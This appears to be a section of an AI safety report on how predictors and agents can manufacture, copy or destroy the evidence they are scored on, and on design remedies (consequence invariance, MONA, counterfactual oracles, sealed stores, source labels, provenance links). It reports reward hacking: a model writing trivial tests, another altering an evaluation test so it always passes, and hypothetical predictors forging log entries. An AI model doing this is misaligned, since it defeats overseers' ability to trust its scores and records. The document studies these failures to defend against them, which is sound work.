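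Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A news recommender, for instance, can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Others had studied such shifts, but their paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked which learning algorithms would learn to exploit them. They call an incentive "hidden" from a learner if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training.

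Two small environments serve as unit tests. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step. The exaggerated prediction adds more than 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step, but removes the other number's entire variance from the error on the next. A learner fails the test if it exaggerates a prediction to reduce its later error.

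The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should defect, and it passes the test if it does. Cooperating corresponds to writing in pump 8's log, which slightly lowers the reward on Monday and raises it on Tuesday.

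Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but large populations often failed the tests, especially when selection was frequent.

One reason is that the outer loop compares results over a longer period than the learners do. But some populations failed even when selection followed every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperating agents tend to receive better rewards. They found a similar effect without an outer loop in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards. Although the algorithm used only immediate rewards, the agent learned to cooperate most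 of the time in 10 of 30 runs. These runs began from a specially chosen starting point, without which the agent always learned to defect.

Restricting a predictor to immediate rewards may not be enough. If the copies that find a helpful line in the log are mostly the ones that wrote it, comparing only Tuesday's scores will still favour copies that write such lines.

Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that the next learner gets the benefit of the previous one's investment. With pump 8, a copy of the predictor that wrote "faulty" on Monday would face another copy's log on Tuesday. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary learners, and every Q-learning run passed. However, in populations of ten with selection after every step, agents still cooperated up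 to 20 per cent of the time.

Context swapping, which rotates learners through different environments, did not work in a more complex simulation of news recommendation. There, showing an article raises readers' interest in its topic, and readers come back more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of readers faster and their interests further. Some change happens in this simulation under any algorithm, and population-based training added to it only when accuracy exceeded 60 per cent. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the environments become increasingly different, so the best behaviour in one may be wrong in another.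 Context swapping also requires separate environments, so it could not keep a learner away from a public web page that the learner had helped to create.

### Language models that alter their own tests

In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code, and the tests formed part of the reward for the code. The test-writing step had its own reward, which depended only on whether the tests were valid and correct, but ordinary reinforcement learning also credited that step with the later reward for the code. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same expected output. Its training reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests.

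Their alternative, MONA, changes what each step gets credit for. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximise the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount on later rewards. MONA maximises only rᵢ + Aᵢ, where Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In the coding experiment, this led to a lower training reward and much better code. For pump 8, an overseer would judge Monday's write without seeing Tuesday's score, and could approve a labelled note while rejecting an unsupported "faulty".

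Under MONA, the overseer's estimate must not depend on what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step exploits could return when it did. MONA also cannot prevent single-step exploits, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. The method may also reduce performance, because agents will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. The researchers did not recommend it for the systems of the time because they considered the risks limited.

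*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes more direct tampering. The experimenters gave a model write access to the environment that evaluated its code, and during reinforcement learning the model altered a test so that it would pass regardless of what the code did. This is equivalent to overwriting a resolver's log, whereas the trivial tests in the Gemini experiment are closer to choosing easy questions. Both teams designed their settings to bring out the behaviour, so we cannot infer from their results how common it is in ordinary use. They also scored code rather than probabilities, but training on log loss would likewise reinforce a write that improved the score.

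### Consequence invariance

Bengio and colleagues want to keep this kind of credit out of Scientist AI's training. In their 2026 paper, they call this property consequence invariance and give informal and formal versions of it.

Informally, training may not reward or select a predictor because of what its deployed answers bring about. This rule applies to the objective, the update rule and the choice of checkpoint (a saved version of the predictor), and it covers consequences that developers observe, predict or merely want. For example, if the scaffold saves every released answer in the log, an answer of "faulty" becomes a self-written record that makes Tuesday's question easier. Training may not give the answer credit for that. Developers also may not keep a checkpoint because it has the lowest error after deployment. They may still choose checkpoints by their error on fixed data, and they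 may train the predictor to forecast what releasing an answer would cause.

The formal version is a symmetry. Let σ be any one-to-one rearrangement of the possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probabilities. Let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q answers the rearranged question. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

J(σQ) = J(Q) and ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

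Training must treat a predictor and its rearranged version alike, both in the training objective and in the probability that an update turns one predictor into another. Bengio and colleagues prove that these rearrangements leave the exact posterior unchanged. They do not require them to leave the predictor unchanged during training, because its early errors will almost certainly be lopsided.

Suppose that pump 8's next inspection is equally likely to find it faulty or sound, and let σ swap the two words in everything that has not yet happened. An objective with a bonus for logs that end in "faulty" would violate the symmetry condition, because it would favour a predictor whose answers lead to that ending over its twin, whose answers lead to "sound". A bonus for any log that agrees with the predictor's answer would satisfy the condition, since the predictor and its twin would earn it equally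 often. But this second bonus is the one that gives a predictor a reason to write to a resolver's log.

Other rearrangements might rule it out, such as one that swaps worlds where the log and the answer agree with equally probable worlds where they do not. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their random walk. Mirror symmetry rules out a predictor that steers the marker towards a point on one side, but not one that steers it back to the centre. The protection depends on how many suitable symmetries the query language can express, which they do not analyse. The informal ban excludes both bonuses. They argue that, in a standard class of cases, an objective that breaks this ban also breaks the formal symmetry, but they leave the exact relationship open.

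They also admit that the formal property is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour. To show a violation, a tester must find a rearrangement that moves the relevant events while preserving the logic of the whole world. Unit tests like those of Krueger and colleagues are much easier to run, but passing them in a toy environment proves little about a large one. Developers can at least check the training code for an explicit reward based on deployment.

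Bengio and colleagues sketch an objective that would satisfy the informal ban:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Q_past contains the predictor's beliefs about the dataset Dₙ and its causes, and Q_future contains its predictions of later events. The operator sg (stop-gradient) lets the second term use the values in Q_past but prevents errors in Q_future from changing them.

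Let a be the probability that pump 7 was faulty. The predicted chance that an inspector's log entry reads "faulty" is then b = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), which is 0.74 when a is 0.8. Suppose a training simulation includes a later read of the log, which returns a "faulty" entry that came from the predictor's own released answer. If training treated this entry as an inspector's and let the loss −ln b change a, the slope of the loss with respect to a would be −0.8/0.74, or about −1.08, so training would push a above 0.8. The stop-gradient prevents the loss from changing a, so the predictor can learn that the log tends to repeat its answers without becoming more confident that the pump was faulty.

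The stop-gradient controls only updates during training. It would not stop a developer from comparing finished predictors and keeping the one with the most convenient logs, so the ban on such selection is still necessary. Bengio et al. have not analysed whether the construction satisfies the formal symmetry. Krueger et al. and Farquhar et al. both note that removing an incentive does not prevent the behaviour. A predictor might still produce misleading records by accident or from a habit it learned elsewhere.

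### Learning which calls to make

A predictor that never learns from its own calls may choose them badly. A pump investigator learns by trial and error which records are worth requesting and when a load test justifies the wear it causes. Bengio and colleagues consider the worry that a system without such practice would lose out to competitors that have it. They reply that the scaffold can make the calls, and that the predictor can learn from records of past tool use in the dataset what a call is likely to return. Given enough old cases, it could learn that the archive is right 80 per cent of the time, and so that consulting it is worth 0.193 nats, without receiving credit for any call of its own.

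This is a good answer for calls that resemble recorded ones, but a weaker one for a new tool or a tool that people have used selectively. Suppose operators ran the load test mainly on suspect pumps, so that 80 per cent of the tested pumps were faulty. With the alarm rates assumed earlier (70 per cent for faulty pumps and 20 per cent for sound ones), the alarm went off in 60 per cent of the recorded tests. On pumps chosen at random, half of them faulty, it would go off in 45 per cent. The predictor can correct for this if the records include the operators' reasons for testing. Otherwise someone has to collect new data, and the system's own calls are an obvious source.

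Bengio and colleagues allow records of those calls to enter the dataset for a later training run, but this reopens the feedback loop between runs. The first predictor's answers influence the scaffold's calls, and the records those calls write help train the second predictor. Neither run reinforces writing these records, because the data are fixed before each run starts. Reinforcement could still happen across runs, depending on how people choose the data and which systems they keep.

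If the developers keep every record and label its source, the second predictor learns what the calls returned, and training does not favour writes that improved the first one's score. But suppose they train the call-choosing component to imitate only past sequences whose final answer the scorer marked right. At first, one sequence in ten writes to the resolver's log. The scorer marks all of these right, along with half of the others, so 18 per cent of the remaining sequences contain the write. If the developers train each new version on the remaining sequences and filter its output in the same way, the share rises to 31 per cent, then 47 and 64.

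Each round is supervised training on a fixed dataset, but the filter doubles the odds of the write every time. Choosing between finished systems by their error after deployment would work like the outer loop in population-based training, with a whole training run as one step. The informal ban would have to cover these choices as well as the updates within a run. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody selects the data to steer what happens after deployment, but they don't analyze how to enforce this.

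## Designs that take away the reward for manufactured evidence

A designer can limit what a written line affects instead of changing how training assigns credit. In the pump log, a made-up "faulty" is rewarded if it reaches the scorer, and it misleads the predictor if it comes back looking like an inspector's entry.

### Separate stores

The simplest design keeps the resolver's records where the predictor cannot write. If the workshop opens the pump and files its finding in a sealed database, writing "faulty" in the maintenance log no longer gains the predictor 0.693 nats. This design adds the cost of opening pumps. The separation must also cover everything the workshop consults. It fails if engineers look at the log when an inspection is inconclusive, or use the log to decide which pumps to open. Choosing pumps at random, or listing them before the predictor starts, avoids the second problem.

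Even with a sealed resolver, the predictor or anyone else who reads the log may mistake the predictor's own line for an inspector's. A snapshot prevents some of these mistakes. The software copies the log before the predictor's first call, and from then on the predictor reads from the copy and writes to the live file. A predictor that writes "faulty" in an empty log and then reads the log still finds it empty and stays at 0.5. If it overwrites an inspector's entry, it can still read that entry in the copy. People who open the live file will find the entry gone, so the log should also be append-only, meaning the software accepts new lines but refuses changes to old ones.

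A snapshot misses whatever happens after it is taken. If there is a 20 per cent chance that an inspector adds an entry while the predictor is working, a predictor with no other evidence loses 0.074 nats on average by not seeing it. The result of a load test also comes too late for the snapshot, so the tool has to return it directly to the context. A copy made on Tuesday morning still contains whatever the predictor wrote on Monday. A copy of the web from before a system's first run excludes the pages its searches created, but it also excludes all recent news. A snapshot also doesn't prevent a loaded prompt from swaying a helper's reply, or a reader from counting one archive result twice.

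### Scoring without the write

Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to remove the effect of an answer on its own score. His counterfactual oracle answers questions about the future, but a separate mechanism occasionally erases an answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle is rewarded only then. It therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

Suppose an oracle is asked whether pump 7 will fail next month. Without a forecast, the pump fails with probability 0.4. If the maintenance crew reads a forecast above 0.3, it services the pump and the probability falls to 0.05. No forecast the crew reads can match the resulting probability, but an oracle scored only on unread answers has a single best answer, 0.4. When the crew reads that answer, it services the pump, and failure becomes unlikely. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that this is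 what we want from a warning about a future risk.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the design with a diagram of two worlds, the actual one and one in which nobody reads the oracle's answer. The reward depends only on the second world, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the actual one. Armstrong (2019) reports in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that the design also works without a reward function, for a plain sequence predictor.

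If the mechanism erases one answer in 20, 1,000 questions yield only 50 scored answers, and the probability of a failure rises by 0.35 each time the crew goes without its warning. The scorer must also be able to find the true outcome after an erasure. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) gives the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors test the treatment when nobody has read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses for planning, so users never lose an answer. The forecast then depends on how well that model represents a world without it.

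A second oracle can undo the design. Suppose two oracles forecast the pump's failure, each answer has an independent 5 per cent chance of being erased, and the second oracle's answer normally leads the crew to service the pump. When the first oracle's answer is erased, the crew still services the pump 95 per cent of the time, so the first oracle's best answer is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 0.07. A crew that read only this answer would leave the pump alone, and the pump would then fail with probability 0.4. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* therefore forbids asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Oracles that run side by side could share one random draw, so that both answers are erased together.

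The same idea can be adapted to tool calls, though the adaptation is this report's own and is untested. The software keeps a second copy of the store that leaves out everything the predictor writes, and the scorer reads only that copy. Suppose the scorer takes the last line of the log as the truth, or the workshop's finding if the log is empty. If the predictor writes "faulty" in an empty log, the live file changes but the scorer's copy stays empty, so the scorer uses the workshop's finding. The predictor gains nothing from writing the entry, but it still gains 0.193 nats from consulting the archive. It also gains nothing from overwriting an inspector's entry, because the copy still contains the original.

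Software can copy a log, so unlike Armstrong's oracle, this design can score every answer without hiding any. But it does not make the resolver more accurate. If the log held an inspector's entry from the start, the predictor could read it, report complete certainty and have zero loss, even though inspectors are wrong one time in ten.

The software also cannot undo a line's effect on people who read it. Suppose an inspector sees the predictor's "faulty" before visiting the pump, and it has the same effect as the leading question described earlier, so the inspector agrees 98 per cent of the time if the pump is faulty and 60 per cent if it is sound. The inspector will then write "faulty" with probability 0.79 instead of 0.5, and the software will keep that entry in the scorer's copy because an inspector wrote it. The predictor can lower its expected loss from 0.693 to 0.514 by predicting 0.79,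 even though the software discarded its line. Discarding the inspector's entry as well would prevent this, but would lose real information about the pump.

Someone also has to decide exactly what to leave out. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that the safety of a counterfactual oracle depends on the exact counterfactual, on how the model represents it, and on interactions between several oracles. According to the paper, the counterfactuals people have some idea how to implement are less safe than some that nobody knows how to implement. If several instances of the predictor share the pump log and the software leaves out only the writes of the instance it is scoring, each instance can still make the others' questions easier.

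### Source labels

Labels keep the text a predictor has written but change how much weight a reader gives it. In the Scientist AI design, direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of programs that someone has run enter the training data as facts. Other text enters as a communication act, which records that a named source made a claim, where and when. "Source S claimed X" can be true even if X is false. Bengio and colleagues also require training to treat X as an unobserved variable, so the predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true as well as who made it.

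In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) illustrate the benefit of labels by imagining an internet flooded with text claiming that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the plain text would learn to repeat the claim. If the text were labeled, the model would learn more from each new copy about the people who make the claim, without necessarily assigning the claim a higher probability.

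The predictor can flood the pump log in the same way. Suppose it has written "faulty" ten times without consulting anything. A reader who mistakes the lines for ten independent inspections reaches odds of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion to 1, that the pump is faulty. If each line is labeled "written by the predictor, no source", the reader's probability stays at 0.5.

Labels have to be reliable. In an earlier example, the predictor wrote half of all entries and always wrote "faulty", so the correct probability that the pump was faulty, given an unlabelled "faulty", was 0.63. With perfect labels, it is 0.9 if an inspector wrote the line and 0.5 if the predictor did. If the software instead fails to label one in ten of the predictor's lines, the probability of finding an unlabelled "faulty" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 if the pump was faulty, and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 if it was sound. The correct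 probability that the pump was faulty is then 0.83, but a reader who assumes that every unlabelled line came from an inspector will wrongly report 0.9.

A copied label can mislead a reader more than a missing one. If the predictor copies an inspector's entry into a second file along with the inspector's name, the name is accurate, but a reader may assume the inspector visited twice and count one entry as two. A unique number for each original entry would reveal the copy. If the predictor puts an inspector's name on a line it made up, the reader assigns a probability of 0.9 when the correct one is 0.5, and nothing in the log reveals the forgery. The scaffold should therefore write the labels, and the store should protect them from later changes. In their survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues found that few systems report keeping records that would reveal tampering.

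The category of facts also leaves a gap, because the output of an executed program counts as a fact and the predictor could supply a program that only prints "faulty". The record should be that this program printed the word, and the reader needs the code to see that the output has nothing to do with the pump. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the labelling process but do not provide an algorithm. They accept that the process may sometimes make mistakes and that an attacker might target the labelling component.

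Even a correct author label does not show what the author relied on. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that current logs show developers which queries and programs a research agent ran, but do not link each claim to its evidence. Rerunning the steps does not recover the links, because the model may make different choices.

### Recording what a verdict rests on

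Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested a memory that stores such links. Their agent publishes software packages and other objects, and remembers which ones have passed verification so it doesn't have to check them again. A library may pass because a model it uses passed, and the model may pass because its signing key was valid. If someone later revokes the key, the revocation notice lists only the key. The memory still says that the library passed, which was true when that record was written.

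The Tether system adds one field to each stored verdict, listing the exact versions of the objects the verdict depends on. A language model fills in this field after each session, while the relevant text is still in its context. Before a later read, ordinary code follows the links through the whole store. If anything along the chain has failed or has a newer version, the code presents the verdict as unsettled, and the agent has to decide whether to check again.

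The researchers tested this on 60 simulated histories. With a memory that lacked links, the agent published 844 (62 per cent) of the 1,364 objects that failed because of something they depended on. With Tether it published 4 (0.3 per cent). It made 2.54 checks per request with Tether, 37 per cent fewer than the 4.05 made by an agent that checked everything, but more than the 1.08 made with the memory without links. Discarding every earlier verdict after any failure was about as safe as Tether but took 32 per cent more checks.

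These results depend on users stating what an object rests on in the same session as its verification. In a smaller test, Tether's failure rate rose from 0.6 to 9.4 per cent when users gave that information in a separate session before the verification, and to 22.1 per cent when they gave it afterwards. Nearly all the failures involved missing links. The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects whose chain was complete, and 40 of 81 whose chain had a missing link. If each link is missing with probability p, a chain of d links has at least one missing with probability 1 − (1 − p)^d, which is 0.49 for three links and p = 0.2.

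Weaker models also missed failures that users mentioned in passing. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both wrote the memory and acted on it, the failure rate was 30 per cent. The histories were synthetic and stated every relation explicitly, so the test does not cover relations that a model would have to infer. Wang and colleagues recommend that an agent check everything if links may be missing and even one mistake would be unacceptable.

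A memory system's own output can mislead it, as one variant of Tether shows. Tether normally works out which verdicts to withdraw at each read and never stores the result. When the researchers stored the withdrawn verdicts as unsettled, the failure rate rose from 0.3 to 2.0 per cent. The model that updated the memory was then reading values that no conversation had supplied, and it more often left failed objects marked as passing.

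In the pump log, linking the predictor's copied "faulty" to the archive result would keep a reader's probability at 0.8 instead of letting the copy raise it to 0.97. If the operator later discovered that the archive's sensor had been broken on 1 March, the software could also use the link to withdraw the copy, and the probability would return to 0.5. Without the link, a reader might mistake the surviving copy for an inspector's entry and report 0.9.

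In the experiments, though, nobody had a reason to leave a link out. A predictor that earns a bonus when two records agree does have a reason, because an unlinked copy looks like a second source. The scaffold could instead link each new line to everything that was in the predictor's context when the predictor wrote it. This would include every source the predictor had just read, but also many that the line did not depend on. In Tether, surplus links only led to extra checks, but they might cause a reader combining evidence to wrongly discount independent records.

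### Choosing the calls

A designer can also control which calls the system makes. The Scientist AI predictor makes none of its own. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages over them, and nothing drives it to run an experiment that would distinguish them. For pump 7 it would report 0.5 without requesting a load test, so the scaffold or a person has to decide whether to run one.

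In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues set three conditions on tool use. The call must be one that "reduces approximation error on the current query", its result must enter the predictor "solely as conditioning information", and the call must not "train the Predictor to steer the world".

Elsewhere, the paper defines approximation error as the gap between the predictor's answer and the exact posterior. By that definition, a long calculation on stored pressure readings could qualify, but consulting the archive might not. If the predictor correctly answers 0.5 before consulting it and 0.8 afterwards, the gap is zero both times. Bengio and colleagues presumably don't mean to exclude the archive, since the same passage allows searches and database lookups. The condition could be read more broadly, as requiring a call to reduce the expected error about the answer itself. The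 archive would then qualify, while a made-up line would not. A labelled note for a later session would also fail, because it doesn't help with the current query. Even on this reading, the condition doesn't protect records, because a tool that returns an inspector's entry and then deletes it reduces the error as much as one that leaves the entry alone.

Using the result only as conditioning information keeps it out of the predictor's weights. But the predictor must condition on the right statement, such as "the system copied the archive's result into the log" and not just "the log reads faulty". The paper requires new documents to be labelled first, so whether the predictor gets the right statement depends on how good the labels are.

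The ban on training the predictor to steer extends consequence invariance to tool calls, but it leaves open how to train a separate component that selects the calls. The paper proposes defining success for such a component as improving J, the training objective that measures how far the predictor is from the posterior. Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for realistic questions, so developers would probably have to estimate the improvement from how well the predictor forecasts recorded outcomes.

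As with scores on the final answer, what this rewards depends on where the outcomes are stored. Training favours gathering evidence if the outcomes come from a sealed file of the workshop's findings, and manufacturing it if they come from the log. Suppose a share w of the outcomes comes from the log and the rest from the workshop. A predictor that has only written "faulty" in the log gives that outcome a probability of 0.5 + 0.5w. If the component can make only one call, writing to the log scores better than consulting the archive once w exceeds 0.6. If it can make two, it does best to consult the archive and copy the result into the log, however small w is.

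Even when old outcomes are sealed, the component that chooses calls can lower the predictor's average loss by adding easy records to the test data. Suppose the predictor has an average loss of 0.5 nats on 100 records, and the component adds 100 records that the predictor can forecast perfectly. The average falls to 0.25 nats, although no forecast about a pump has improved. Developers can prevent this by fixing the test questions and their weights before the component makes any calls.

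The scaffold could also choose calls by a written rule that people can inspect. For each possible call, it would get the predictor's probability for each result and its probability of a fault given that result. It would then make the call with the largest expected reduction in log loss. This rule would choose the archive over a line that the predictor can already predict will read "faulty".

The scaffold can partly check these answers using conservation of expected evidence. This would expose a predictor that now reports 0.5 but assigns probability 1 to reading "faulty" and then reporting 0.9. If the predictor instead treats a line written by coin toss as an inspector's entry, the check would miss the error, and the scaffold would value that line at 0.368 nats and choose it over the archive, which is worth 0.193. So even an open rule for choosing calls needs a predictor that can identify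 which records are its own.

Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a tool-using Scientist AI agent to later work. They also warn that their safety analysis would not cover a predictor trained on feedback from its own interactions. The table compares how the designs treat each kind of call.

| Design | Gathering evidence | Manufacturing evidence | Destroying evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed resolver | Rewarded | Earns nothing, but can still mislead readers | Costs the predictor only if it still needs the record |
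| Snapshot before the first call | Misses records added later | Hides new lines, but not those from earlier sessions | Predictor can still read the record; readers of the live file cannot |
| Append-only log | Unaffected | Allowed | Blocked |
| Scoring against a copy without the predictor's writes | Rewarded | Earns nothing unless people react to the line | Earns nothing unless people react to the loss |
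| Source labels | Inspectors' entries keep full weight | Made-up lines get no weight if the labels are true | Allowed |
| Links to what a record rests on | Results lose their weight if their basis fails | Copies count once if no link is missing | Allowed |
| Learned choice of calls, rewarded for better forecasts | Favoured if the outcomes are sealed | Favoured if the outcomes are writable | Can pay if the outcomes are writable |
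| Scaffold that picks the most informative call | Favoured | Avoided if the predictor recognises its own lines | Allowed if the call also returns information |
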